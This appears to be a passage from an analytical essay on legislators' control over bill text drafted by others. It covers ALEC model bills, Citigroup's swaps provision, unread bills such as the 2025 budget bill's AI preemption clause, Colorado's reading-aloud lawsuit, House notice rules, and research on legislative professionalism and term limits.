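If model bills replace work that legislators cannot do themselves, the legislators with the least help should use them most. Hertel-Fernandez tested this with an internal ALEC scorecard for 1995, which listed 231 enactments in 49 states. The median state had enacted three. He checked claims from ten states and matched nearly all of them to actual laws.

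To measure capacity, he used a survey in which state legislators rated how much time they gave to various activities. He compared their time on campaigning, casework and local projects with their time studying bills and building support for them. He also used an index of legislative professionalism, which combines salaries, spending on the legislature and the length of sessions. Another scholar, Lynda Powell, had argued that interest groups should be more powerful in professional legislatures, because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more.

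The results for ALEC were the opposite. After controlling for ideology and for whether legislators saw business or labour as their supporters, his model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in the state where they spent the most. A one-standard-deviation rise in professionalism was associated with nearly two fewer laws. The model also predicted eight laws in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. California's legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills that year, the second-highest number in the country, but the state was among those that enacted the fewest.

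Hertel-Fernandez looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. On average, 15% of the bills they wrote or sponsored matched an ALEC model, but the median was only 3%, so a minority relied on ALEC heavily. The predicted share was 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative member than for the most liberal, and being a Republican added about seven points. Members with no committee leadership posts took 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more, who would usually have had better access to committee staff.

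He also argues that a lack of capacity matters most among conservatives. For the most conservative legislator, the predicted share was 35% with no leadership posts and 10% with at least three. But the term he added to each analysis to test this idea was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. The wide gaps among conservatives may largely result from the form of his models, in which one influence multiplies another.

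These are correlations from a single year, now more than thirty years old. Committee leaders differ from other members in experience and ambition as well as in staff. However, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's later data showed a similar pattern over a longer period. Legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions were more likely to introduce and enact ALEC's bills.

The two sets of results fit the view that lobbying provides free labour to allies, because most users of ALEC's bills already leaned its way. They also fit the possibility that some members may not understand the bills they introduce, since those who most need a ready-made bill are usually the least able to check it. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate who co-chaired the legislature's progressive caucus, said in 2013 that even some caucus members introduced ALEC bills because they sounded good for business. "We don't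 know what we don't know," he said, adding that the governor might have signed the bill by the time they found out.

### What the sponsors said

Reporters for the 2019 investigation asked legislators about their use of model bills, and the Center for Public Integrity published the accounts of 44 who had introduced or signed on to them. Most knew which organisation had written the bill and had no qualms about using it. "We should not spend all of our time creating the wheel," said James Sanders, a Democratic state senator in New York. Others said that companies and interest groups had more time to study what a bill would do.

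Some legislators had reasons for wanting identical laws. Bo Watson, a Republican senator in Tennessee, defended an agreement that makes it easier for doctors to work in several states but is useful only if those states pass similar laws. Melissa Melendez, a Republican in California's Assembly, said she started with a goal of her own and then searched online or asked think tanks for a model bill that would achieve it.

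A quarter of the 44 could not remember where the idea had come from, and several more had not realised that an interest group had written the bill. Kay Khan, a Democrat in Massachusetts, first said that she and a colleague had written her bill to tax sugary drinks. After speaking to an aide, she said that the American Heart Association had apparently been helping in the background. The investigation's main article, which draws on more than 50 interviews, reports that half the sponsors knew they had used a model bill, but 20 either did not know their bill's source or claimed to have written part of it. Five insisted that they had written their bills themselves, although several passages in each matched a model almost word for word.

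These interviews probably understate the problem, because some legislators did not return calls, and those with something embarrassing to explain had the most reason not to. The interviews also mostly concern who wrote a bill, and a sponsor may know that ALEC wrote her text without knowing what its definitions do. Several legislators said they had tailored a bill to their state, but the reporters found that the differences were usually minor. A sponsor who made only minor changes may have read the model and liked it, or may not have read it.

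Whether these legislators' authority was nominal depends on what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Melendez chose the model to suit her aim, so a different aim would have produced a different bill. Thomas Murt, a moderate Republican in Pennsylvania, is at the other extreme. He signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator in the newspapers' database, and 13 of them became law. Members there recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author. One of the 72 protected the company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims. Murt told the reporters that he would never support limiting asbestos victims' ability to sue.

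Murt put his name on something he opposed, but he was the main sponsor of only one of the 72 bills, a ban on smoking at work. Most of the 72 failed, and the few that became law would probably have passed without his name on them. It matters more how many of the members who voted for those few knew as little as he did, but this can't be determined from the interviews.

Joe Haveman, a Republican senator in Michigan, worked with a lobbyist on his state's version of the same asbestos bill. He agreed with the draft and thought it a matter of fairness, but he also said, "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it." If he had refused, the lobbyist could have asked somebody else. A sponsor in his position controls little more than whose name goes on the bill. Majorities decide whether these bills pass, and they often reject them. Legislators introduced the Asbestos Transparency Act in at least 32 states,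 and it became law in 12.

A national group can have a great deal of influence even if legislatures often refuse its bills, because it can try in every state. If each of fifty legislatures independently had a one-in-five chance of passing a model bill, the group could expect ten laws, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 70,000. The energy company Enron, which worked through ALEC to open up state electricity markets, won only part of what it wanted in Oregon, but 24 states adopted some form of deregulation between 1997 and 2000. Oregon's legislators kept real authority over their state's law, but Enron and its allies had much more say over which question legislators across the country considered.

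ALEC's influence depends partly on what its legislators would have done without it. Hertel-Fernandez assumes in his dissertation that they would have written different laws, and he acknowledges that he cannot test this. ALEC's reversal on prison policy offers one possible test. In the 1990s it promoted long mandatory prison sentences, and it later promoted bills to reduce the number of prisoners. If the sponsors of the earlier bills went on to introduce the later ones, without any change in their voters or their party, ALEC was probably supplying some of their aims as well as their text.

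### Citigroup and the swaps bill

Outside groups write federal bills too, and the Swaps Regulatory Improvement Act, a 2013 House bill, is an unusually well-documented case. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had required banks with federally insured deposits to move some of their trading in swaps, a type of financial contract, into separate companies that could not draw on federal support. The 2013 bill proposed to let banks keep most of that trading.

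That May, The New York Times, which had obtained emails about the drafting, reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of the bill that the House Financial Services Committee had approved. The committee had taken two crucial paragraphs almost word for word from a text Citigroup had prepared with other banks, and lawmakers had made two words plural.

The House passed the bill in October 2013 by 292 votes to 122. By then the newspaper's account had been public for five months and the Treasury had objected to the bill, so members could easily find out who had written it and what it would do for banks. The size of the majority, which included dozens of Democrats, suggests that most members either agreed with Citigroup or did not object strongly enough to vote no.

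The Senate never voted on that bill, but in December 2014 congressional leaders put a nearly identical clause into a spending bill that would keep most of the government open. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Nancy Pelosi, who led the House Democrats, publicly attacked the clause before the vote. The government's funding was about to run out, and House members could not vote on the clause separately, so those who opposed it could vote against it only by voting against the whole spending bill. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206, the Senate passed it by 56 to 40, and Citigroup's exemption became law.

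## Voting on bills that members have not read

Opponents of Citigroup's clause knew what it said and still had to choose between accepting it and voting against the whole spending bill. Members also vote for clauses they have never heard of. When Hale does that, how well the law matches her wishes depends on whoever advised her to vote yes, even though nobody has outvoted or overruled her.

### Why bills go unread

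In February 2009, House and Senate negotiators filed the final text of an economic stimulus bill at about 10:30 one evening. It ran to 1,100 pages and 175,000 words, over 60,000 words more than the version the House had passed about two weeks earlier. Debate began 13 hours later. In *Information Control*, a study of leaders' power in the House, Curry (2011) calculated that reading the text at 200 words a minute would take about 14.5 hours without a break. The House passed the bill that afternoon, and only seven Democrats voted against it.

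Few bills are that long, but members face more text than they used to. The average new law grew from 2.5 pages in the 1940s to more than 16 in the 2000s, while recorded votes in the House rose almost fivefold, according to Curry's *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* (2015).

More time to read bills would help members less than one might expect, because many bills consist of changes to existing law. A school-bus bill might strike "and" from subsection (b)(3) and insert "or". A member would learn nothing from that line unless she also read subsection (b) and knew something about how the Department of Transportation applies it. Curry writes that reading a bill is "far from enough", since most members lack the technical knowledge to see what a proposal would do. A member outside the committee also has little reason to try, because she is unlikely to get a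 bad clause removed even if she finds one.

Curry argues that leaders add to these difficulties on purpose. He interviewed thirty members and staff and analysed important bills from 2001 to 2008. He found that before a markup, a committee typically lets other members' aides look at the draft in its own office for a few hours, often on the day before. They may take notes but not copies. Staff mark each copy with the name of the office it is meant for, so that they can tell who has taken one. One aide described a committee that released a draft 15 hours before the markup, although its rules required 48 hours' notice. Amendments were due 24 hours before the markup, so the deadline had passed before the draft was released.

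Once a committee has approved a bill, its text is public, but party leaders can still bring it to the floor at short notice or rewrite it through the special rule that sets the terms of debate. The share of special rules that changed a bill's text in this way rose from 5.7% in the 1989–90 Congress to 32.9% in 2007–08. A former leadership aide told Curry that Lee Hamilton, when he chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, would take a ten-page bill to the Rules Committee and get thirty pages back.

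Some of these late changes help ordinary members, since leaders often use them to address complaints from their own side. Several of the aides Curry interviewed also said they could prepare for a late draft because much of its wording came from earlier bills. But he found that leaders used such tactics strategically, to help their priority bills pass and where outside groups might otherwise have had a great deal of influence. That pattern is hard to explain by disorganisation or a crowded calendar alone. Curry later developed the argument in his book *Legislating in the Dark* (2015). A Washington Monthly review summarised it as saying that a party cannot both deliberate fully and pass its programme efficiently, and that the House has probably sacrificed too much deliberation.

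### Voting on somebody else's word

Members who have not read a bill rely on people who know more about it. Hale might have a committee summary, her party's note on the bill, her transport aide's view, and letters from groups she likes or dislikes. She may also read only parts of the bill. One member told Curry that with large spending bills "you could only look at the parts that you cared about".

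In 1969, the political scientist John Kingdon asked House members how they had decided particular votes. *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* reports that they relied heavily on fellow members, choosing colleagues who knew the subject and shared their general outlook. If such a colleague on the transport committee supports the school-bus bill, Hale might learn little more by reading it herself.

Advice from an opponent can be just as useful. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance, most of them long and technical. The political scientist Arthur Lupia polled 339 voters in Los Angeles as they left polling stations. He found that voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters, while those who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

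This is good evidence that knowing one fact about who supports a proposal can substitute for knowing what it contains. The evidence is about voters, though, and each proposal covered one subject in which the industry had an obvious stake. Legislators are harder to test this way because few read a long bill in full, and those who do tend to be specialists who differ from their colleagues in other respects.

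Long bills also create a problem that Lupia's voters did not have. Suppose a bill contains 200 provisions and Hale agrees with her party's leaders on 95% of questions. If her disagreements fall at random, she should expect to dislike about ten provisions, and the chance of her liking all 200 is less than one in 28,000. Her leaders' advice to vote yes may still be right, because she may care more about the other 190. In that case, she votes as she would have after reading the bill, but misses the chance to ask for changes to the ten.

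A cue can also be out of date. A colleague who studied the committee's version cannot vouch for thirty pages that the Rules Committee added last night. Or everyone may be relying on somebody else when nobody on Hale's side has looked at the clause.

Advisers may also have reasons to leave things out. Party leaders present bills in ways that encourage members to support them, and Curry finds that this usually works. The finding is hard to interpret because members already mostly want what their leaders want. Hale's authority depends on what happens when she and her leaders disagree.

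### Pages 278 and 279

On 22 May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act by one vote. It contained most of President Trump's domestic programme, including tax cuts and more money for defence and immigration enforcement. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) reports that several Republican factions had threatened to vote no, and that leaders were still settling the text the evening before the vote. The final version, 1,037 pages long, reached the floor at 10.40 p.m. Members had eight hours overnight to read it, which would have required reading more than two pages a minute.

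Pages 278 and 279 barred states for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated artificial intelligence, with some exceptions. According to The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, the clause threatened 20 laws already in force in California and 30 bills before its legislature.

On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who had voted for the bill, posted that she had not known about the clause. She called it a violation of states' rights and said she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there", as Fox News reported. Two days later, at a House hearing on AI, she said, "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security." The week before, Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, had told constituents he had not known that the bill limited judges' power to hold people in contempt for disobeying court orders, and that he would have voted against that measure.

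Neither clause was secret. A committee had approved the contempt clause three weeks before the House voted. Democrats had objected to the AI clause throughout the debate, and Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania said he had raised it on the floor. Anyone on Greene's staff who had followed the Democrats' speeches could have told her about it.

Republicans had little reason to follow those speeches closely, because Democrats opposed the entire bill and their warnings therefore revealed little about any one clause. Greene's own side talked about taxes and the border, and she took the rest on trust. She told Fox News that she should have "been able to trust Republicans" not to destroy federalism. For years, trusting her party would have been a reasonable way to vote on questions of state power, since Republicans usually said they favoured the states, but it failed on a new subject where her leaders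 wanted a national rule.

Greene and Flood may have known more than they admitted, though nobody else can be certain what they had read. The Times noted that Republicans often use a bill's size as a convenient excuse for having voted for unpopular provisions. Flood was facing a hostile audience and may have found it easier to admit ignorance than agreement. Greene's account is more credible, because she raised the matter herself, drew ridicule for it and promised to vote against the next version if it kept the clause.

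If Greene did not know about the clause, her ignorance may have changed the outcome. One member's vote seldom decides anything, but a single switch from yes to no would have defeated this bill, and other Republicans had spent weeks winning concessions by threatening to vote no. Greene could have demanded that leaders remove the two-page clause, which most of her colleagues were not thinking about. Leaders might have refused and found another vote, but she had as much bargaining power as a House member ever gets, and she did not use it on this clause.

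Other Republicans voted yes despite objections they already had. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania said that members of the conservative Freedom Caucus, nearly all of whom had supported the bill, expected "MASSIVE improvements from the Senate". Because mistakes in a bill can still be corrected in the second chamber, members have less reason to be careful when they first vote on it.

### How the clause came out

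People outside Congress did much to get the AI clause removed. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that more than 260 state legislators signed a letter against it, dated the same day as Greene's post. The clause would have taken away their powers, so they had a strong reason to find and understand it. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it.

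In the Senate, critics argued that the clause broke the Byrd Rule, which bars matters unrelated to the budget from the kind of bill that can pass by a simple majority. Republicans on the Commerce Committee rewrote it on 5 June so that states that kept regulating AI would lose federal broadband money. Later they cut the ban to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. A handful of Republican senators still objected, and because Democrats were united against the clause and the Republican majority was slim, they were enough to block it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

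The clause was less unpopular than the lopsided count suggests. Republican leaders had been trying to save a version of it until shortly before the vote, and many senators joined a side that had already won. The House then passed the Senate's text, which did not contain the contempt clause either.

Several things made the correction possible. Senators could vote on the clause by itself, which the House's procedure had not allowed. The bill had to go back to the House, where Greene's vote would count again. Nearly six weeks passed between the two votes, and the people the clause would have hurt included state politicians with lawyers, staff and access to reporters. The clause would probably have become law if leaders had inserted its two pages into the final text on the last night, or if it had hurt only a few thousand unorganised people.

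The clause's meaning was still unsettled after weeks of publicity. At the June hearing Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, defended it by saying that the federal government was asking states to pause enforcement, not ordering them to. Under the text the House had passed, no state "may enforce" such laws.

### Reading a bill aloud

Legislatures have long had rules to stop members from voting on text they do not know. The oldest requires a clerk to read each bill aloud several times, usually three, on different occasions. English parliaments did this by the sixteenth century. Before printing was common, reading aloud was the only practical way to tell members what a bill contained. By 1791 printed copies had made the practice unnecessary, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called the three readings "purely nominal". Many American states wrote the requirement into their constitutions anyway.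 Kentucky's highest court ruled in 2018 that a clerk could satisfy it by reading only the title, as long as legislators had the full text on their desk computers.

The reading requirement in Colorado's constitution is harder to avoid. Each bill must be read "at length" on two different days in each chamber unless every member present agrees to skip the reading, so a single member can force one. The Colorado Supreme Court case *Markwell v. Cooke* (2021) arose after a senator insisted on a reading.

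In March 2019 the state Senate took up a 2,023-page bill that reorganised the laws on professions and occupations. A committee had approved it unanimously. Senator John Cooke, a Republican, asked for a full reading, although he was a main sponsor and presumably knew what was in the bill. Two staff members took turns reading aloud for about three and a half hours. The Senate's secretary then had the bill loaded onto several computers, and between four and six of them recited different parts at once, each at about 650 words a minute. The chamber's Democratic leaders refused requests to slow them down. The computers finished after about four hours, and nobody could have understood them. If four ran throughout, they recited roughly 620,000 words, which would have taken one clerk more than 50 hours at 200 words a minute.

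Cooke and two other Republicans sued, and the court ruled for them 4–3. The majority consulted dictionaries from 1866 to the present and concluded that the noise was not reading under any definition. It also held that the rule was meant to prevent hasty legislation. But it refused to tell the legislature what would count as reading, and it struck out a lower court's order that the Senate read bills intelligibly and at an understandable speed.

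Justice Monica Márquez, dissenting, thought the constitution required only that somebody utter every word aloud, which the computers had done. Both parties had taken similar shortcuts. In 2003 a Republican majority had fifteen people read different pages of a 28-page redistricting bill at once, and in 2017 about a dozen staff read a 600-page budget in half an hour. Members asked for at least 33 full readings in the 2019 session, and the legislature meets for only 120 days a year. Justice William Hood, also dissenting, noted that in 1978 the court had let the legislature record votes by copying an earlier attendance list, so that every member marked present was recorded as voting yes unless someone objected.

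Neither the majority's nor the dissent's position would ensure that members understand the bills they vote on. The dissent would let machines meet the reading requirement with noise, and the majority would apparently accept a clerk reading clearly to an empty chamber. In March 2021, less than two weeks before the ruling, US Senate clerks read aloud all 628 pages of a pandemic relief bill. A reporter noticed one senator who seemed to be following the text.

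A right that any one member can invoke is most useful for delay. It gives the minority something to trade and may allow people outside the chamber time to study a bill. Using the computers removed that time. The case had cost Colorado taxpayers more than $53,000 in legal bills by the day of the ruling, according to The Colorado Sun (2021).

### The 72-hour rule and its waivers

The US House relies on advance notice, and its rules once required bills from committees to be available for three calendar days. That could be far less than 72 hours. As Curry notes, a bill that a committee approved at 1 a.m. had used up a calendar day by the time the House met again at 6 a.m. The House now counts a full 72 hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives* explains that the requirement also covers bills that have not gone through a committee.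 The 72 hours can start when a draft becomes available, but the bill that members introduce must then be identical to it.

The majority can set aside the 72-hour requirement whenever it likes. A special rule usually waives all points of order against a bill, the objections a member could use to enforce the requirement. In the period Curry studied, leaders almost always waived them. Leaders can also bring the bill up under suspension of the rules, which needs a two-thirds vote.

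Special rules are exempt from the 72-hour requirement, even though they can rewrite the bill. They have to wait only one legislative day, and the House can waive that delay by a two-thirds vote or by first adopting another special rule that waives it for later ones. The Rules Committee approved such a waiver by six votes to three on 3 June 2026, according to the House Rules Committee's *Waiving a Requirement of Clause 6(a) of Rule XIII* (2026).

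So Hale might read a bill on Monday and then vote on Thursday on a version only a few hours old. In Colorado, any member can enforce the reading rule, and members use this power to obstruct. The House leaves enforcement to the majority, whose leaders are the most likely to want a quick vote.

### Publishing Senate text before the vote

The House, with rare exceptions, puts bills and proposed amendments online before it considers them. In the Senate, staff can see proposed amendments on an internal website about fifteen minutes after the clerk receives them, but the public cannot. The Congressional Record prints them only after the day's proceedings have ended, so the Senate can adopt an amendment before the public can read it.

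On 12 November 2026 a group of organisations from across the political spectrum wrote to Senate leaders, asking them to publish bill text as soon as members receive it. NPR's *Senators don't always share bill text online before votes* (2026) reports that lobbyists with contacts in Senate offices can often find out what is under consideration, while the press and even Congress's own research and audit agencies have to guess. Daniel Schuman, who helped write the letter, cited Congress's quiet repeal in 2013 of parts of a popular law on members' financial disclosures and insider trading.

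The R Street Institute's *Public Access to Senate Legislation* (2021), a letter from 41 organisations including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, had made much the same request five years earlier. Advocates now hope for a change when the new Congress meets in January. An aide to Alex Padilla, the Democrat expected to chair the Senate's rules committee, said the senator was open to ideas. John Thune, the Republican leader, did not respond to NPR.

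### Whether notice changes votes

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether reading and notice rules change how members vote. Comparing rushed bills with others would not settle the question, because leaders choose which bills to rush. If minority members vote against rushed bills more often, the haste may have annoyed them, or leaders may have rushed those bills because they were already controversial.

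Leaders waive notice rules on their priority bills, which is some evidence that notice matters. They would have less reason to do so if a few more days of scrutiny made no difference. However, deadlines explain some of the waivers, and a leader may fear the delay itself more than anything members would learn from it.

In Colorado, the court victory for reading bills aloud did not change what became law. After the trial court's order, the Senate had the professions bill read intelligibly and passed it, and the governor signed it six weeks after the computers had finished reading it. This is a weak test of whether better-informed members vote differently, because the bill had broad support and its own sponsors had brought the case. The swaps bill is a better test, because members had five months to learn that Citigroup had largely written it, and the House passed it by a wide margin.

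The 2025 budget bill suggests that publication helps mainly by alerting people outside the legislature. Flood did not notice the contempt clause, though it had been public for three weeks. Senators removed the AI clause after people with a reason to read it had explained it to them. A Senate publication rule would let such people read amendments earlier, though perhaps only minutes earlier when senators vote on an amendment the same day they propose it. The rule would also make it easier to study the effect of publication. Senators can already read amendments on their internal website, so if they began to vote differently once the public could read the text too, the most likely cause would be what outsiders told them.

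## What lets legislators keep control of text they did not write

State politicians fought the AI clause because it threatened their own powers. Most clauses don't threaten anyone so well placed to notice, so a legislature has to rely on its own ability to catch and undo a drafter's choices.

### Staff, time and pay

American states differ widely in how well they equip their legislators. *Legislatures Under Stress* (Kousser 2025) counts ten professional legislatures, twelve citizen legislatures and 28 in between. Professional legislatures resemble Congress in pay and hours, while members of citizen legislatures usually have other jobs. Reformers strengthened many legislatures from the 1960s on, partly in the hope that expert staff would make lobbyists less powerful. If they were right, better-equipped legislatures should depend less on other people's text.

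Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, tested this on nearly 400 laws covering twelve policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, such as safe haven laws, which let a parent give up a newborn without being prosecuted. They compared each state's law with every earlier one on the same subject using cosine similarity, a measure that considers only how often each word appears. It multiplies the two texts' counts for each word, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list of counts (the square root of the sum of the squared counts).

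Suppose one bill contains only the words "school", "bus", "seat" and "belt", and another contains those four words plus "grant", with each word used once per bill. The score is 4 ÷ (√4 × √5), or 0.89, which becomes 89 on a scale of 0 to 100. Jansa and colleagues gave each law the highest score it reached against any earlier law.

Professional legislatures copied less. The predicted similarity score was 20.7 points lower in California, the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, the least professional. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was about 14 points. For comparison, Indiana's safe haven law of 2000 scored 71 against the Texas law of 1999, which seems to have been its template. Indiana changed the age limit for infants and protected the identity of the person who leaves the child. Scores were about nine points higher where an outside group had circulated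 a model bill. Professional legislatures copied less whether or not there was a model bill.

Staff spending may be the most important part of professionalism, but the evidence is uncertain. When Jansa and colleagues analysed it together with salaries and session length, an extra $100,000 in staff spending per legislator lowered the predicted score by 3.9 points, and the other two had no clear effect. However, the data broke one of the method's statistical assumptions, and in a version of the analysis that did not need it, the staff result was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

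Copying less also does not necessarily mean having more control. Oklahoma's 2011 law on the use of deadly force in self-defence scored 88 for similarity to Florida's, but Oklahoma had made a large and apparently deliberate change by extending the protection to people at work. A low score can mislead too, because a lobbyist in Sacramento can write an entirely original bill.

Later work suggests that legislatures with few resources use them selectively. Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, found across 18 policies that these legislatures reworked complex bills about as much as well-resourced ones did, but copied more on simple bills. It makes sense for a legislator with one part-time aide to save that aide's time for complex bills. The pattern may also be partly mechanical, since a complex bill probably contains more references to a state's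 own agencies and existing statutes, and any sponsor has to change those references.

Copied laws may work less well. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports Jansa's finding that states that copied more were about 12% less successful at registering organ donors. States that copy their laws may also have less money to spend on signing up donors, so the wording may not be the cause.

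Legislators who lack time or expertise can also pass a vague law and let an agency write the details as regulations that most of them will never vote on. Boushey and McGrath (2016), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States*, counted about 291,000 regulations that state agencies proposed between 1990 and 2010. They used the pay gap between senior executive officials and legislators as a proxy for the gap in expertise. The officials earned $86,919 on average and the legislators $29,311, in 2000 dollars.

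They compared each state with itself over time, allowing for national trends, the number of laws passed and the size of the state workforce. When the pay gap widened by $1,000, agencies proposed slightly more than one extra regulation a year. In Louisiana the gap ranged from about $46,000 to $97,000, which implies almost 60 more regulations a year at its widest than at its narrowest. In 2008 Louisiana's legislators voted to raise their own salaries from $16,800 to $37,500, their first increase since 1980, but the governor vetoed the raise after a public outcry.

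The two studies differ on which resource matters. Boushey and McGrath found an effect for salaries but none for session length or spending per legislator, while Jansa and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Both could be right, since they measured different things. But pay is a rough guide to expertise, and Boushey and McGrath acknowledge that federal mandates may have driven some of the growth in regulation. A count of regulations also doesn't show whether legislators disliked them. Legislators' own impressions do at least suggest that resources matter. *Legislative Careerism, Institutional Resources, and Administrative Influence over Legislative Policy Making*, by Ozymy, Rey and Stanton, found that members of more professional legislatures perceived less bureaucratic influence over lawmaking.

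Congress built up its expert staff in the 1970s and then cut much of it. After Republicans won the House in 1994, they cut the House's committee staff by about a third, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science since the 1970s. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, shrank from over 5,000 employees in 1980 to about 3,000 in 2015. The Congressional Research Service lost roughly a quarter of its staff over the same period.

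According to TaxProf Blog, George Yin connects the loss of expertise to a long decline in "structural" tax bills, which repair how the tax system works. The parties also grew further apart in those decades, which would have made such bills harder to pass however many experts Congress had. Because there is only one Congress, researchers cannot separate the two causes as they can by comparing the fifty states.

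### What term limits took away

In the early 1990s, 21 states limited how long legislators could serve, mostly through ballot initiatives. Six later lost their limits to court rulings or repeal. The rest capped service at six to twelve years, according to *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011). In Michigan, for example, newcomers made up 60% of the lower house in 1998 and 84% of the upper house in 2001. Lobbyists, officials and staff faced no such limits, so the reform comes close to an experiment in removing only the legislators' experience.

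A 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states, reported by Carey, Niemi and colleagues in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, found that governors and agencies gained influence over legislation in states with term limits, while majority-party leaders and committee chairs lost it. Survey answers are opinions, however, and legislators in those states had heard years of predictions of this shift.

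A governor's budget request is a draft that legislators did not write, so how much they change it is a more direct, though still rough, measure of their control. Kousser compared the percentage by which legislatures changed the request in four states before and after term limits, and in two states that never had them.

| State | Term limits | Change to governor's request, earlier period | Later period |
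|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 16.2% | 6.7% |
| Colorado | Yes | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Oregon | Yes | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Maine | Yes | 26.5% | 19.2% |
| Illinois | No | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| New Mexico | No | 2.1% | 5.1% |

The average fell from 14.8% to 8.0% in the states with term limits and rose from 2.8% to 5.6% in the other two. All six states moved as the theory predicts, but six is a small sample, and Illinois and New Mexico started so low that they had little room to fall. Results also varied by subject within states. The share of the health care request that California's legislators changed fell from 26.8% to 3.6%, while the share for higher education stayed just under 10%. In Maine, changes to higher education fell from 22.8% to 4.8% while those to health care grew. Inexperience should have affected both subjects. A legislature may also leave a budget alone because it agrees with the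 governor, or because the governor has already allowed for its objections.

Evidence is mixed on whether term limits strengthen lobbyists. In a 2001 survey cited in the Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing*, 74% of lobbyists said legislators knew less about issues than before term limits, and over 60% said interest groups had gained clout. A 2023 Civil Beat opinion piece that favours term limits reports that lobbyists told Kousser they now got to write more bills themselves, but it also cites a 2011 study that found no significant difference between legislators' perceptions of special interests in states with and without limits. Niemi and Rulison's explanation for the mixed results is that new members need lobbyists' information more but trust it less, and that lobbyists lose the veteran allies they had spent years cultivating.

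Power may also have moved to legislative staff under term limits, but the evidence is weak. Carey, Niemi and Powell, in *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, thought power was moving towards governors and "possibly legislative staffers". A later digest of the research, Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits*, found little sign that either staff or lobbyists had taken over. Legislatures did respond to term limits by hiring more experienced staff and training new members. In California, bills did not become narrower or simpler, and Niemi and Rulison suggest that members may have relied more on their staff's drafting skills. If so, the statutes would not have shown that legislators knew less.

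Some of the damage from term limits may have been temporary. For *Testing the Limit*, Butcher (2020) interviewed 101 legislators and concluded that legislatures had largely adapted. Boushey and McGrath found no general rise in regulation after term limits, although agencies in Arizona and Ohio proposed more rules in the year the limits took effect. States that adopted term limits often did so because voters already distrusted their legislatures, so these states may have differed from others in ways that no comparison can fully adjust for.

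### A second text to compare

A member who has only one draft has to work out for herself what it leaves out. A rival drafter will point out many of the omissions and, if the member can vote on the rival's text, will also limit how far the first drafter can depart from what she wants.

On the earlier scale of school-bus rules, existing law was at 2, Hale wanted 5, and a chair who wanted 9 got 8 in a take-it-or-leave-it vote. Suppose the minority party's staff write an alternative at 4, and Hale can choose between the two. The alternative is one step from what she wants, so she will reject anything from the chair above 6. The chair therefore offers 6. Hale gets a law closer to what she wants, even though the minority's bill never passes and she drafts nothing herself.

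If the House does not vote on the minority's text, Hale is back to 8. House rules let the minority party hire about a third of each committee's professional staff, so alternative texts usually exist, but the majority controls whether they reach the floor. In 2021 the majority took away the minority's right to attach an amendment to the last motion before a bill's passage.

Rivals also have to want different things. If the chair and the only interested lobby both prefer 9, a second draft does not help. Even adding a second, opposing adviser did not help the legislature in the laboratory experiment on committees, but the participants, unlike Hale's aide, could not ask the advisers to explain their disagreement.

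A second chamber can use its own votes to change or block what the first has passed. In the British study of twelve bills, the House of Lords contributed to most of the opposition's successes, and the US Senate removed the AI clause. In California, however, Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser found in a 2004 report for the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) that the legislature screened out fewer bills after term limits, and that the Senate was increasingly gutting and rewriting Assembly bills. The rewriting kept control of the text within the legislature, but Assembly members lost some of their control to the Senate.

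Campaign donors seem to have noticed a similar shift. The theory of real authority suggests that one way to see who holds it is to watch whom outsiders court. Apollonio and La Raja's *Term Limits, Campaign Contributions, and the Distribution of Power in State Legislatures* compares donations before and after term limits. Party leaders lost ground in donations relative to other members, and money moved towards the upper chamber, where former members of the lower house often take their experience.

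Governors can be another check. In 2014 Missouri's governor, Jay Nixon, vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model, according to Jansa and colleagues.

Groups that write bills can use them to weaken their rivals. Unions have often been the best-organised opponents of business-backed bills in state capitals, and several ALEC model bills aim to reduce unions' income. The Niskanen Center summarises Hertel-Fernandez's later research as finding that conservative networks shifted state policy and weakened their political opponents. Matt Grossmann, however, found in his own study that Republican gains in the states did not transform the size or scope of government. Even if Grossmann is right, a legislator in a state with weaker unions would have fewer people to tell her what a labour bill leaves out.

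### Punishing a drafter

Legislators can dismiss an aide, stop taking a lobbyist's calls or cut an agency's budget. Whether threatening to do so works depends on how long the relationship is likely to last.

Suppose a lobbyist could slip a definition worth 30 to his client into Hale's bill, with an even chance that she would find out and refuse to see him again. If each year of access to her is worth 10 and she expects to serve twelve more years, he would lose 60 on average by cheating, so he leaves the definition out. If a term limit will remove her in four years, he would lose only 20 on average, so he puts it in. She can still deter him by warning colleagues who will remain in office, since he would lose access to them as well.

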